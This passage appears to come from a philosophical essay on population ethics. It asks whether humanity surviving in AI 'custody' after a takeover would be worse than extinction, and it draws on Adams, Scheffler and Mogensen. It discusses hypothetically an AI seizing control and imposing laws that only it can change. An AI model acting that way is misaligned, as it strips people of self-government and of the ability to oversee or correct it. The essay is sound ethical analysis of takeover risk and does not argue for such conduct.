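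Adams also proposed a solution to some of Parfit's puzzles about population. He suggested that above a certain number of people alive at a time, having more people with the same average quality of life would not be better. He thought growth would probably be good if there were only a few tens of thousands of us, but saw no such benefit with four billion already alive. Suppose the threshold is 100,000. A reserve of a million people would then be as good in this respect as a planet of a billion, while shelters for ten thousand would be below the threshold. The principle covers only how many people live at once, not how much better a longer history would be.

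### What we value now

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks how we would react if we knew that we would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after we died. He thinks few people would be indifferent, and few would try to work out whether the happiness lost outweighed the suffering avoided. Most would feel "profound dismay", and many of the things they were doing would seem less worthwhile.

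Cancer research is one example. A cure may be a long way off, and it would be valuable mainly because it would help many people over a long time. The asteroid might hit before researchers find a cure, and it would cut short the benefits of any cure they did find. Yet researchers happily work on cures they do not expect to live to see. Scheffler concludes that, in some significant respects, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

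If people in custody could have children, they would keep much of what Scheffler thinks we need. Their friends and families could outlive and remember them, and their traditions could continue. Scheffler writes that such connections make the future seem more like a party we had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. Cancer research might still lose its point, because an AI that could find the cure would not need human researchers. Political reform would lose some of its point too, since people could never end the AI's control, the most important political fact about their lives. But raising children or playing in an orchestra would still make sense.

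If custody allowed no births, it would resemble another of Scheffler's cases, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have children. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe people in this case losing interest even in food, sex, art and nature. If Scheffler is right, the earlier table's full welfare of 1 per life is too high for the last generation. A lower figure would barely change the reason from lives, because the last generation's share was already almost 0, but it would make a large difference to anyone who cares mainly about people alive now.

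This part of Scheffler's argument depends on what people expect. An extinction that nobody foresaw would not make anyone's work seem pointless beforehand, and people who did not know that custody was permanent might keep campaigning for reform. But Scheffler also thinks that what happens after our deaths matters to us in its own right, so even an unforeseen extinction would destroy something we care about.

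### The loss of self-government

Suppose that an AI kept as many people alive as free survival would have, all just as happy, and let them make the same discoveries and works of art. Suppose it also gave them fair laws that only it could change. The share would be 1 on the reason from lives, and also on the reason from achievements unless a just community has to govern itself. Yet many people would think that humanity had lost something important. An adult who lives under a competent guardian she never chose can reasonably object, even if the guardian manages her money better than she did.

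Neither of Parfit's reasons records this loss directly. They register only its effects on happiness or on science, art and moral progress.

Adding self-government to the list of things that matter clearly makes custody worse than free survival, but not automatically worse than extinction, because extinction also ends self-government. Custody would be worse than extinction only if subjection were bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh everything good in the lives of the people subjected. If each life would otherwise be worth 1, subjection would have to take away more than 1. If it takes away 0.3, a billion years of custody is still far better than extinction.

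History gives us some reason to doubt that custody would take away so much. Billions of people have lived under rulers they could not remove, and many of them seem to have been glad to be alive. Others have valued political freedom enough to risk death for it. But most of them hoped that their children or their country would be free afterwards, which extinction would make impossible.

### Whether the ranking should guide action

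Some people who worry about AI think it hardly matters whether custody or extinction is worse. In one online exchange, a participant compared people who survived a takeover to monkeys, whose habitats humans have largely taken, and objected to treating survival as a consolation. Others, who expected AI systems to spare some people, agreed the outcome would still be very bad.

On the total view, if free humanity would have settled space, even the best Earth-bound custody would save only 10⁻¹⁶ of the value that extinction would destroy. Almost any useful work on keeping control of AI would then do more good than replacing extinction with custody.

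The opposing argument starts with the people who would be killed. If a takeover happened, reducing the chance that it killed everyone by five percentage points would save 400 million people now alive, on average. That is a large number even if a much larger one is also at stake. We might be able to achieve this reduction by giving AI systems a slight concern for human survival, even if we failed to align them fully.

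Mogensen's discussion of decision theory gives another reason to doubt that custody's share should count as almost nothing. When a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes, someone with unbounded utilities may prefer the gamble to every one of its possible outcomes. To rule this out, extensions of the standard theory require utilities to have an upper limit. Suppose that the utility of *N* future lives is *N* ÷ (*N* + 10¹⁶). Then 10¹⁶ lives have a utility of 0.5, and 10³² have a utility of almost exactly 1. In choices between gambles, the best Earth-bound custody would have a share of about 0.5 instead of 10⁻¹⁶. This formula is only an illustration, since the theory does not specify how quickly utilities should level off. Mogensen also notes that many people find it incredible that they must level off at all.

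Before a takeover, the ranking may make little difference to what we should do, because better alignment and security would reduce the risk of both outcomes. The ranking would matter a great deal if we had to choose between them. Suppose AI systems had already taken control and offered everyone a comfortable life, but people still had one way to resist, which would either restore human control or get everyone killed. Someone who maximizes expected value should resist if the chance of success exceeds custody's share. A total utilitarian who expects free humanity to settle space should resist even if the chance is one in a trillion.

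So people who say that custody is practically as bad as extinction are committed to risking everyone's life for a tiny chance of freedom, unless they also think that nobody has the right to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.
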